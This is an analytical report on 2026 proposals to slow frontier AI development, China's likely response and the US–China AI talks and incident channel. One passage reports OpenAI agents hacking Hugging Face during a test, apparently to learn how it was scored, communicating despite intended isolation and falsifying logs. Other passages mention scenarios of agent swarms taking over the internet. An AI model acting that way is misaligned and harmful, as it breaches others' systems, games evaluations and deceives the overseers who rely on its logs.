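In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Fortune (2026) lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta among the signatories. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, but they did not call for an immediate slowdown.

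On 12 September, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, arguing that companies had to slow down because AI was increasingly speeding up the development of its own successors. He also feared that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of agents like the one that attacked Hugging Face could take over the internet. He thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger if companies spent it making models safe. He proposed putting independent evaluators inside AI companies, then coordinating the pace of development among democracies, and finally seeking agreement with authoritarian governments.

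Amodei's condition, quoted by Qian in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, was that democracies should not slow down by more than their lead over Chinese projects. He therefore wanted to keep that lead as large as possible. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to block sales of powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to crack down on smuggling and on access to data centres abroad. The Commerce Department's November rule on rented chips did part of what he asked.

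At the end of November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) described a halt to AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable" and proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much more capable model to improve future ones. Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the 14-day wait by about two weeks. The US government had not ordered any slowdown by then, so China had no American policy to follow.

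### How Beijing reacted

On 14 September, Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun answered a question about Amodei's first essay by calling for all parties to work together on AI. He said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026). Guo was rejecting a plan that combined slower American development with tighter controls on China. In the remarks quoted, he did not say what China would do if the United States slowed down without such controls.

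The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook" in an editorial. Its news report *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* quoted the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, who predicted that no company would really slow down because each wanted the others to do so while it kept going. Li Yong, a researcher at a Chinese trade association, called the talk of runaway AI a cover for companies whose huge investments had not yet given them an overwhelming lead. Both men were speaking to a state newspaper, and neither is an AI scientist. Some Chinese AI scientists, including Andrew Yao, have warned of human extinction from AI.

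There is less evidence about China's response to the July letter. Hajdari (2026), in *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit*, wrote that Beijing had shown no sign of wanting to slow down. She inferred this from China's support for open models and its new international AI organisation, and did not cite an official response to the letter.

Beijing's past behaviour is a mixed guide because its policy has not simply followed Washington's in either direction. Chinese leaders have tended to tighten control of technology when they felt strong, so an American slowdown that let China catch up might make them more willing to regulate. The head of the Ministry of State Security has called for faster work on a system to manage AI security risks, and those risks could include dangerous capabilities.

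*How to pace the US frontier*, from the AI forecasting group AI Futures Project, suggests that China might follow a US slowdown because it also wants AI development to be safe. That is plausible, but Amodei's conditions would make it harder for China to follow. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society told the Associated Press that, from Beijing's perspective, it was unclear what cooperation on safety would look like while Washington restricted China's access to compute.

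### How far behind Chinese models are

If Beijing did not follow, the outcome would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were and why. Researchers usually express the gap in months. They take a Chinese model's score on a set of tests and work out how much earlier an American model first reached it. If a Chinese model released in September matches an American one from March, the lag is six months.

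In spring 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Chinese models lagged American ones by about seven months, and the US government's testing centre estimated about eight. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives a later figure of six and a half months across dozens of tests. Britain's AI Security Institute compares open-weight models with closed ones, which is not quite the same comparison, although many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. In July it found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well on cybersecurity tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The lag was six to ten months in its tests between January and September 2025.

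The gap can look much smaller on other scales. Hajdari reports that Stanford University's 2026 AI Index put the best American model 39 points, or 2.7 percent, ahead of the best Chinese one in March. In earlier editions, these points came from ratings based on which of two anonymous answers users preferred. If that still holds, a 39-point lead means users preferred the American model about 56 percent of the time. Two models can be that close in everyday conversation and much further apart on difficult programming or hacking tasks.

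All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. If American companies keep their best models in-house for longer than Chinese companies do, the true lag is larger than the published one.

### What Chinese developers take from American models

American companies now spend more than half of their compute on methods related to reinforcement learning, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many solutions to a problem and learns from the ones that work. A developer that trains its own model on the resulting answers, a method called distillation, gets some of the benefit without running all the failed attempts. In one experiment, training a small DeepSeek model on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model raised the small model's score on a mathematics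 test from 14.6 to 45.8 percent. Because DeepSeek owned both models, the experiment is evidence that distillation works but not that the company copied an American rival.

Most of the evidence that Chinese developers copy American models comes from the companies that object to it. In September, Anthropic reported that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The same month, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract American models' abilities. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies used distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

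The White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had made similar accusations by the summer. But mtslive's *America First*, a newsletter essay that leans towards the idea that Chinese progress depends on American progress, acknowledged that its evidence for the link was mostly "a few interesting tweets". Anthropic's count is better evidence, but it measures how much the firms collected, not how much their models improved as a result. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in keeping competitors away from its models.

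There are other reasons for caution. Thorbecke (2026), in *US panic is missing the point on Chinese AI*, notes that Elon Musk told a federal court that distillation was "standard practice" in the industry. Many people in China use Claude through unofficial resellers, and Qian told Thorbecke that treating all such accounts as part of systematic copying was probably an exaggeration.

Chinese developers have also made important advances of their own. DeepSeek devised multi-head latent attention, which compresses what a model has to keep in memory while it processes a long text. According to mtslive, American companies have adopted several techniques that Chinese companies pioneered. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, judging by papers at the field's main conference, though many of them work in the United States.

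ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, has banned his company's AI division from distilling other companies' models. AI Under Heaven's *The Imitation Trap* cites a Chinese report that he thought copying Claude could narrow the gap but would make it hard to take the lead. Another report said he wanted to avoid angering the White House. Either way, ByteDance, one of China's richest AI developers, expects to manage without distilling other companies' models.

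Three sources give fairly similar estimates of what would happen if Chinese developers could no longer follow American work. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* counts several ways of following, including distillation, theft, published research and cheaper use of methods that American companies have already proved. Saif Khan, a researcher in Washington quoted in the Hindustan Times article, considered only distillation. AI Futures Project estimated how long China would need to catch up if American progress stopped.

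| | Lag in 2026 | Without American work to follow |
|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk | 6–7 months | Lag of 13–14 months |
| Khan, in Hindustan Times | 3–6 months | Lag almost twice as long |
| AI Futures Project | 4–8 months | About a year to catch up with a halted United States |

These estimates are informed guesses about something nobody has observed. They suggest that American work saves Chinese developers roughly three to seven months, which is a lot, but that China would keep advancing without it.

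### Why a steady lag does not prove dependence

Chinese models could stay about half a year behind American ones even if neither country copied the other, so a constant lag does not prove that China depends on American progress. Suppose each country reaches a new level of capability every six months, and China started six months later because it had fewer chips. The lag will stay at six months for as long as both keep up that pace. Growing supplies of compute and a shared scientific literature could keep them moving at similar speeds, just as common causes can lead both countries to similar policies without either copying the other.

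The size of the lag says more than its steadiness. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimated in 2025 that having ten times as much compute was worth a lead of one to two years. 80,000 Hours puts the American advantage at about 16 times. If each tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, the expected lead is:

log<sub>10</sub>(16) × 1 to 2 years ≈ 1.2 to 2.4 years

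The measured lag is only about half a year, so something is making up for China's shortage of chips. Distillation and more efficient Chinese methods could each be part of the explanation. The calculation is also crude, because American compute is split among several competing companies, which use much of it to serve customers.

A change in access would provide a better test. Anthropic tightened its defences after discovering in August that Chinese firms could extract the reasoning behind its models' answers. It says the new measures have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent and may cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. If Chinese developers depend heavily on Claude, they should fall further behind over the following months, and ByteDance should lose less ground than the others if Zhang's ban is working. By early December it was too soon to tell. The November chip rule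 will make the result harder to interpret, because it should also slow Chinese developers.

### Whom withholding a model delays

*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyses the narrower decision of whether a developer should publish the weights of a model that could be used for both attack and defence. It covers misuse, not competition between countries, but it precisely states the idea that withholding something delays only people who can't get it elsewhere.

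He distinguishes sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, from defenders, such as the many people who maintain software. If the developer withholds the weights, both groups look for an adequate substitute by building a model, stealing one, distilling one or waiting for a foreign release. Each group has a rate, λ, at which it tends to find one:

Average wait = 1 ÷ λ

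Chance of having a substitute after t years = 1 − e<sup>−λt</sup>

In Commey's main example, λ is 0.95 a year for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders.

| | Adversaries | Defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 1.05 years | 1.43 years |
| Chance of a substitute within one year | 61 percent | 50 percent |

Withholding therefore delays the defenders more than the adversaries it is meant to stop. In Commey's analysis, whether to publish also depends on the benefits of wide access, the extra protection from having many defenders, misuse by less skilled attackers, and the harm from being unable to recall the weights. He then compares four policies on a scale of overall welfare, where only the differences between policies matter.

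| Policy | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Selected defenders first, then publication after 1.72 years | −1.07 |
| Immediate publication with safeguards | −1.11 |
| Permanent control by the developer | −1.46 |
| Immediate publication with minimal restrictions | −1.96 |

The first two are nearly tied. Commey warns against treating 1.72 years as a recommendation, because it is close to the two-year maximum he allowed. His inputs are illustrative. When he tried 2,048 combinations of them, publication with safeguards came out best in 44 percent and permanent control in 18 percent, but these shares changed considerably with the ranges he chose.

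He also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate substitute, in which case withholding leaves the state's abilities unchanged and may deprive defenders of a useful tool. For China, the effect of withholding depends largely on where its substitutes come from. In Commey's model, the rates for separate routes to a substitute add up, so if independent research supplied half of a rival's total rate, closing every other route would double its average wait for a substitute but not prevent it from getting one. The model does not account for a rival putting more effort into its own research after losing access. Commey also warns that a lag between release dates differs from the time an actor needs to find a substitute, so the six-month figure can't simply be converted into a value of λ.

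### The case for slowing down alone

Some advocates of a slowdown think the United States could begin without China. AI Futures Project suggests starting with a temporary pause, which the government could enforce by making companies use all their compute to serve customers. A longer-term rule might reserve 70 percent of compute for customers and 25 percent for published safety research, leaving 5 percent for making models more capable. Another option would let companies use AI in their research as long as the models were at least nine months old.

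The group's estimates imply that the United States could slow down for a while without giving up its lead. If China needed a year to close a gap of about six months, it would be advancing at roughly half its present speed. The United States could then halve its own speed and at first lose little of its lead. If China came too close, American companies could speed up again.

American companies cannot yet protect their models against a determined state, so if they raced to build a far more powerful system, China might steal it soon afterwards. The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down while improving security could give the United States a larger lead when it mattered most than racing would.

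ChinaTalk reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two kinds of restraint. Limits on compute or on the use of AI in research would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. Longer safety testing before release might not shrink it at all. If following American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies hold each new model back for another six months, Chinese developers are delayed about as much as American ones. But ChinaTalk points out that delaying releases does not slow the growth of capabilities inside American companies.

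### Objections to slowing down alone

The most serious objection is that the American lead is too short. Lifland, who works at AI Futures Project, thinks it would take many years of slower development to make the risk very small, but the group estimates that the United States could gain at most about a year by acting alone. In an example with invented numbers, the group puts the chance of an irreversible AI takeover at 75 percent at full speed and around 40 percent under American regulation that kept the country ahead of China. That reduction would be valuable, but the remaining risk would still be enormous. Lifland therefore wants an immediate pause followed by a serious attempt to negotiate with Beijing.

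The estimate of a year could also be wrong. Chinese developers would keep their chips, their engineers and everything they had learned from American models. They might also become more independent if American companies shut them out, much as the chip controls gave Beijing a stronger reason to support domestic chipmakers. Anthropic describes compute as the most important ingredient of frontier models, so the American lead would be more secure if China remained short of chips. But a slowdown would also give Chinese chipmakers more time to catch up.

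Qian doubts that Washington would slow down even if its lead were large enough to let it. People she met there wanted more controls on China so that the United States would be comfortable slowing down, but none could tell her how large a lead would be enough. She attributes this to anxiety about China that benchmark results do little to calm. Trump's response to Amodei's essay fits her account. He said that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI, wins".

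Hidden progress is a problem for both routes. Mtslive sees an advantage in American companies slowing their releases while continuing their research, because they would keep their lead. But Amodei mainly fears AI speeding up its own development, which happens inside the companies, so delaying releases would leave much of that danger in place. It would also give Beijing little reason to follow, since Chinese officials would see a rival that was still advancing and just sharing less.

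## What the two governments have agreed on AI so far

If the American government doubted that China would follow its example, it could try to get China's agreement first. The two countries have held official talks about AI since 2024, under two American presidents. They have agreed to keep humans in control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, to exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. None of these agreements limits AI development.

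### The first agreements, in 2024

In March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted an American resolution on "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, and in July it adopted a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Each country co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both were easy to support because General Assembly resolutions are not binding and these two did not cover military uses.

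At their November 2023 meeting in California, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI, and their officials met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, officials from the National Security Council and the State Department led the American side, and the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side. The two sides issued no joint statement. American officials said afterwards that they had raised China's misuse of AI, while Chinese officials said they had objected to American restrictions.

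The Geneva channel did not continue after the change of president. Asia Society blames this mainly on staffing, because neither side had sent people with both technical knowledge and authority over frontier models. Staffing may have mattered, but Donald Trump revoked Biden's main AI order on his first day in office, so a better-staffed channel might have ended too.

The clearest commitment came in November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and, according to both governments, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The commitment covers only the final decision, so a leader could still act on a false warning from an AI system. Neither government explained how the other could check its compliance.

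### A dialogue that only Beijing announced

China usually addresses its proposals for governing AI to the whole world. Its Global AI Governance Action Plan, published in July 2025, calls on countries to assess AI risks, work towards a widely accepted safety framework, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. It sets no limits on what developers may train or release. But by calling for threat sharing and emergency responses, Beijing endorsed the general idea of an incident channel more than a year before it agreed to one with Washington. Asia Society expects China to keep steering AI governance towards the UN and its own proposed World AI Cooperation Organization, which would be based in Shanghai.

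When Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, Chinese officials announced an AI dialogue as a formal result of the summit. Washington published no matching statement. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* summarises the American list of results, which included Boeing aircraft and beef, and does not mention AI. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, reports that the leaders discussed guardrails but signed nothing.

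Reuters reported on 21 July that the two governments were planning AI talks. According to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators said that Washington wanted to talk because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, and that it would tighten its controls on Chinese AI anyway. Roytburg (2026) reports that the first AI dialogue under Trump took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September. Officials had already met in Geneva before Trump returned to office.

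### The September texts compared

Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments then published separate lists of results instead of a joint document. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), which Tulsa Today reprinted as *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs released *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

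| | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence'" | No statement on the name; "AI" throughout |
| Talks | The two countries "established" the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment of" the China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI" | "to exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" |
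| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incidents | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | Agreement to establish "a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The lists match so closely that the negotiators probably settled the English wording together, and the difference between "by" and "in" November is minor. Both governments wrote only that they had agreed to set up the incident channel, so it did not exist yet. China also listed the two armed forces' wish to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible, but did not connect it with AI.

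The one real disagreement is over what to call AI. Trump announced on 22 September that his administration would call it "super intelligence". In a speech to the UN that day, he said he hoped other countries would do the same, the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports. After meeting Xi, he wrote that the Chinese leader "seemed to like" the new name. The White House went further and listed the name's use as an agreement between the two leaders.

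Beijing avoided contradicting Trump. A Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "attaches importance to the US side's position and respects the US side's wording", as translated in The Straits Times' *China says it ‘respects’ Trump’s ‘super intelligence’ switch from AI*. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), the spokesperson added that countries could seek consensus as the technology developed, implying that there was none yet. Trump had openly asked other governments to copy a very minor American policy, but China kept its own term.

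Researchers generally use "superintelligence" for AI that far exceeds human abilities, which does not yet exist, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for all AI. So someone who reads the American text literally might think the incident channel is for a future emergency, when it could apply to systems already in use.

### How the incident channel could work

Neither government has published rules for the channel, which some people have compared to the Cold War "red telephone". Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was still describing the channel as something the two sides had agreed to create.

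Specialists who spoke to VOA suggested how it might operate. Taken together, their suggestions come to four steps:

1. A developer discovers a serious incident and reports it to its own government.
2. Officials decide whether the incident passes a threshold that both countries have agreed.
3. If it does, they notify an office in the other country that has technical staff to assess it.
4. If the incident affects nuclear command systems or something equally critical, the message quickly reaches both leaders.

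OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July 2026, during a cybersecurity test. The break-in is a useful test case because Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba also share their models there. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, later found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that about 1,200 had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, though OpenAI had meant to isolate them from one another. They seem to have attacked mainly to find out how the test was scored. They also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs, according to a VOA report that cites Reuters.

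Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger for a notice was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. The Hugging Face attack would qualify. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. By that standard, Washington would probably not have had to tell Beijing about the Hugging Face attack. A low threshold could produce many notices, since an OpenAI agent had also broken into an Australian government health portal and other developers reported similar incidents. With a high threshold, China might not hear about a type of failure until it had hurt somebody.

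Triolo said both governments would first need rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents to domestic authorities. The United States has no general federal AI law to require this, and California's SB 53 requires reports to go to a state office. Chinese law already requires companies to report cybersecurity incidents to the authorities, but those rules were written for hacked networks and may fit badly when a developer's own agents do the hacking.

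A reporting rule would also have been of limited use in the first days. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI did not conclude until 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Until then, American officials could have told Beijing only that somebody had attacked Hugging Face, which was already public by the 16th. Because the agents had tampered with logs, OpenAI's first account might have been wrong. The two governments would need a way to correct earlier notices without appearing to have lied.

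A useful notice could give the time of the attack, the systems affected, the internet addresses the agents had used and whether the company had stopped the agents. If the victim had been a Chinese company, the most important information would have been that no American official had ordered the attack. Chinese officials would have had little reason to believe this without evidence, because a government that had ordered an attack could also call it an accident.

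The best evidence would be the agents' instructions and the surviving logs, but these could also reveal how the model hacks and how its developer tests it. The US government classifies its own tests of models' cyber abilities, so officials might not be able to share the details that would make their account convincing. Triolo thought the channel could remain useful during periods of tension, but that its survival would depend on how well it protected sensitive information.

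### What happened in Shenzhen

Bessent set out American hopes for the Shenzhen summit on 10 November, in a speech reported in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgement. Such an exchange would have been more specific than anything in the September texts.

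Trump and Xi met on 19 November, three days after Washington tightened its rules on AI chips. The official Chinese account contains little of what Bessent had hoped for. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi said both countries should coordinate to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

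The Chinese Foreign Ministry also reported that Trump called for cooperation on "super intelligence", using his term. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) notes that the ministry did not describe any specific safety mechanism.

Bessent made a larger claim the next day, telling CNBC that the two presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Later in the interview, he described a narrower agreement that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the first version would clearly cover a drone choosing a target.

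Even the narrower version, if Beijing confirmed it, would extend the Lima commitment from nuclear weapons to conventional war. But Xi's reported remarks were about AI in general and did not mention military decisions. So far the only evidence of a military agreement is Bessent's account, and he may have been interpreting those remarks or describing something the leaders had said in private. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work or be monitored. The governments would also have to decide what makes an operation "major", and whether a human who approved a mission in advance would count as "involved" in everything that followed.

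The claim that the leaders agreed on "minimum guardrails" is even weaker. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) puts the phrase in quotation marks in its headline and opening sentence but names no speaker in either place. The phrase does not appear in Xi's or Bessent's reported remarks and has no known official source. It may be a journalist's summary, or a translation of one. The same article reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without discussing a definition, which would be a poor basis for agreeing on guardrails.

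Trump and Xi also issued a declaration with Vladimir Putin in Shenzhen. The three leaders reaffirmed that nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks. None of the reported points deals with AI.

Back in Washington, Trump said at a press conference on 20 November that the United States and China could work together on safeguards for super intelligence (SI), as Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026) reports. He also said, "Whoever wins SI wins." Reports of the Shenzhen summit do not describe a separate session of the AI Dialogue, so it is unclear whether the exchange both governments had promised for November took place. The leaders' next opportunity to meet was the G20 summit in Miami in December.

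### Who could carry out an agreement

Mistrust is one reason the results are thin. Another is what Asia Society calls an "expertise-authority gap" in both governments, where the people who know how to test frontier models have little power. As a result, there may be nobody to carry out an agreement between the two presidents.

CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has most of the US government's experience in testing frontier models, but it depends on voluntary arrangements with developers and cannot stop a release. Its political position is also weak. In April 2026 the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days into the job because he had worked for Anthropic. In June officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing evaluations while they put Trump's order on model testing into effect.

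The National Security Agency has more influence, but an intelligence agency is an awkward partner for opening talks with China. The Treasury has a leading role because the AI talks grew out of Bessent's trade negotiations, but it has little background in AI policy and Bessent's staff is small. After an incident like the one at Hugging Face, CAISI might understand the technical report best, the National Security Agency could judge the threat, and the Treasury could call Beijing, but no office is responsible for all three.

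China has a similar problem. The Foreign Ministry represents the country in AI talks but has little technical expertise and cannot direct the Cyberspace Administration, the industry ministry or the armed forces. The safety network CnAISDA includes researchers who could discuss dangerous models with their American counterparts, but it has no formal authority to negotiate. One of its members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, is on the US Entity List, which would complicate its participation.

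The two sides may also mean different things by safety. Some Chinese researchers argue that they need access to a model to assess its dangers, and officials in Washington can easily take this as a request for American technology. Liu Chong of the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a think tank linked to the Ministry of State Security, has proposed that the two countries develop shared terms for AI risks. The joint glossary by Brookings and Tsinghua University is an unofficial precedent that officials could build on with little downside for either country. The incident channel will need shared terms too, since a threshold is useless if the two sides disagree about what counts as an "incident".

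Asia Society expects progress over one or two years, through expert exchanges on testing, political oversight and a few narrow measures to build confidence. It thinks biological and nuclear misuse may be the easiest subjects to start with, because neither government wants biological or nuclear weapons to spread. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss, because Washington accuses China of hacking American infrastructure and stealing American technology. Yet the two governments will most likely use the incident channel to discuss cyberattacks by AI agents, so they may have begun with one of the harder subjects.

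### Why the agreements contain no limits

The commitments so far concern what the governments tell each other and who makes certain military decisions. A developer in either country could train a model of any size, use AI to speed up its research and release the result without breaking these commitments. Bessent's exchange of testing practices would not have changed this unless one of the governments then required the tests.

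Trump says he opposes limits on AI because they would make the United States lose its lead and the economic growth he expects from the technology. At the Asia-Pacific meeting in Shenzhen he said that AI had "some bad elements" that needed careful management, but he opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026). In September he had dismissed fears about AI's threat to humanity as a "sick conspiracy" to help China. His objection to global rules does not rule out a deal with China alone, and he has accepted talks and an incident channel. But his argument about the American lead would apply to any limit, including one that China had agreed to keep.

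Washington has not publicly proposed a limit on new AI models, so Beijing has not had to reject one. In September Xi told Trump that the two countries could exchange views and "together guard against the misuse or malicious use of AI", according to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). Chinese officials and state media have objected to American calls for a slowdown, saying they spread fear and would protect the American advantage. Cui Fan, a Chinese trade scholar, told Global Times that Washington appeared to want to manage the risks jointly while keeping its technological lead. If Chinese leaders share his view, they would probably see a limit on new models as a way to keep China in second place.

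Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may be close to the most the current relationship allows. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, so neither has much reason to accept restraint. He still thinks talks could help each government understand the risks. Melanie Sisson of Brookings was somewhat more hopeful, telling VOA that later agreements could build on even a modest one in November. The Shenzhen summit fits McGuire's view better, because the official Chinese account describes no specific safety mechanism and the only evidence for the understanding on military decisions is Bessent's statement.

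## When rival states can agree to limit AI development

The AI agreements between the United States and China do not limit how fast either country can develop the technology. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, helps explain what would have to change before either country accepted a limit. Political scientists have long used it to study why rival states so seldom agree to build fewer weapons, even when both would gain from having fewer.

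### A game with two choices

Suppose each government chooses either to limit the development of frontier models or to race. The table gives invented values for each outcome, first for the United States and then for China.

| | China limits | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States limits | 50, 50 | 0, prize or disaster |
| United States races | Prize or disaster, 0 | 20, 20 |

If both limit, they get the benefits of AI at a safer pace. If both race, they spend more and run more risk, and neither gets ahead. A country that limits alone loses the lead and gets nothing. A country that races alone wins a prize worth 100, unless its haste causes a disaster worth −400. If r is the probability of disaster:

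Value of racing alone = 100 × (1 − r) − 400 × r = 100 − 500r

A government that expects its rival to limit AI development will do the same if 50 ≥ 100 − 500r, which is true when r is at least 0.10. At that level of danger an agreement needs no inspectors, because neither government would want to break it. The threshold depends on the payoffs, and if the disaster were worth −900, an r of 0.05 would be enough. Each government acts on the risk it believes it faces, so one that thought the risk was 2 percent would not limit development even if the real risk were 20 percent.

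When r is 0.02, racing alone is worth 90, and each government would rather cheat than keep the agreement. Inspection can change that. Suppose each country has a probability q of catching the other if it cheats, and that both then go back to racing:

Value of cheating = 20 × q + 90 × (1 − q) = 90 − 70q

This is at most 50 when q is at least 4/7, or about 0.57, so inspectors could miss about four cheats in ten and still deter cheating.

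Mutual racing is also stable. A country whose rival is racing gets 20 by racing too. If it limits instead, it gets 20 if it catches the rival in time and nothing if it doesn't. Two governments can therefore keep racing even though both would prefer mutual limits. Each government's choice depends on how likely it thinks the other is to keep its word. With r at 0.02, a government must be at least 80 percent confident that its rival will comply before it limits if q is 0.6, but only 20 percent confident if q is 0.8. Better detection makes cheating less attractive and protects a country that wrongly trusted its rival.

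### What rivals know about each other

Real developers also decide how careful to be while they race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that choice. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first powerful AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, its AI has a 70 percent chance of working and a 30 percent chance of causing a disaster.

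A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. When e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster. When μ is high, skill matters much more than cutting corners. Armstrong and colleagues worked out the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing its own. Putting two teams into their formulas gives these probabilities of disaster:

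| | Teams know no one's capability | Each team knows only its own | Both teams know both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full enmity (e = 1, μ = 2) | 0 | 33 percent | 42 percent |
| Half enmity (e = 0.5, μ = 1) | 0 | 56 percent | 42 percent |

Information raises the danger because a leader that knows its rival is close takes fewer precautions. When both capabilities are known, the leading team's safety level equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With full enmity (e = 1), a leader that is 0.3 ahead chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70 percent chance of disaster. It would have chosen a higher safety level if it hadn't known its rival was so close.

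The second row has an exception. When each team already knows its own capability, also telling it its rival's capability reduces the danger if enmity is low and skill matters little compared with taking risks. Lower enmity also helps in the two-choice game. If a government found its rival's victory tolerable enough to value limiting alone at more than 20, it would no longer race just because its rival did.

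The United States and China are close to the model's case in which each side knows both sides' capabilities, because researchers regularly publish estimates of how many months Chinese AI models lag behind American ones. But the teams in the model cannot make agreements, and knowing a rival's capability is different from knowing whether it has kept an agreement. An inspection that revealed only whether a country had exceeded a limit could be useful, even if a more detailed inspection that revealed who was ahead would make both sides less careful.

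### Why arms control is rare

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of secret cheating only partly explains why arms control is rare, because a state can always prove its compliance by letting inspectors in. States often refuse, the paper argues, because inspection has to reveal enough for a rival to detect cheating without revealing so much that the rival could use what it learned to win a war or an arms race.

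In Coe and Vaynman's model, one state can arm in secret and the other can respond with sanctions, an arms build-up or an attack. The first state decides whether to admit inspectors. If inspections reveal only whether it is complying, some agreement is always possible, however tempting it is to cheat. If they also expose military secrets, there may be no level of inspection that satisfies both sides. In the game above, the need to detect cheating sets a minimum for q of 0.57, the need to protect secrets sets a maximum, and no agreement is possible if the maximum is below the minimum. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman find that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

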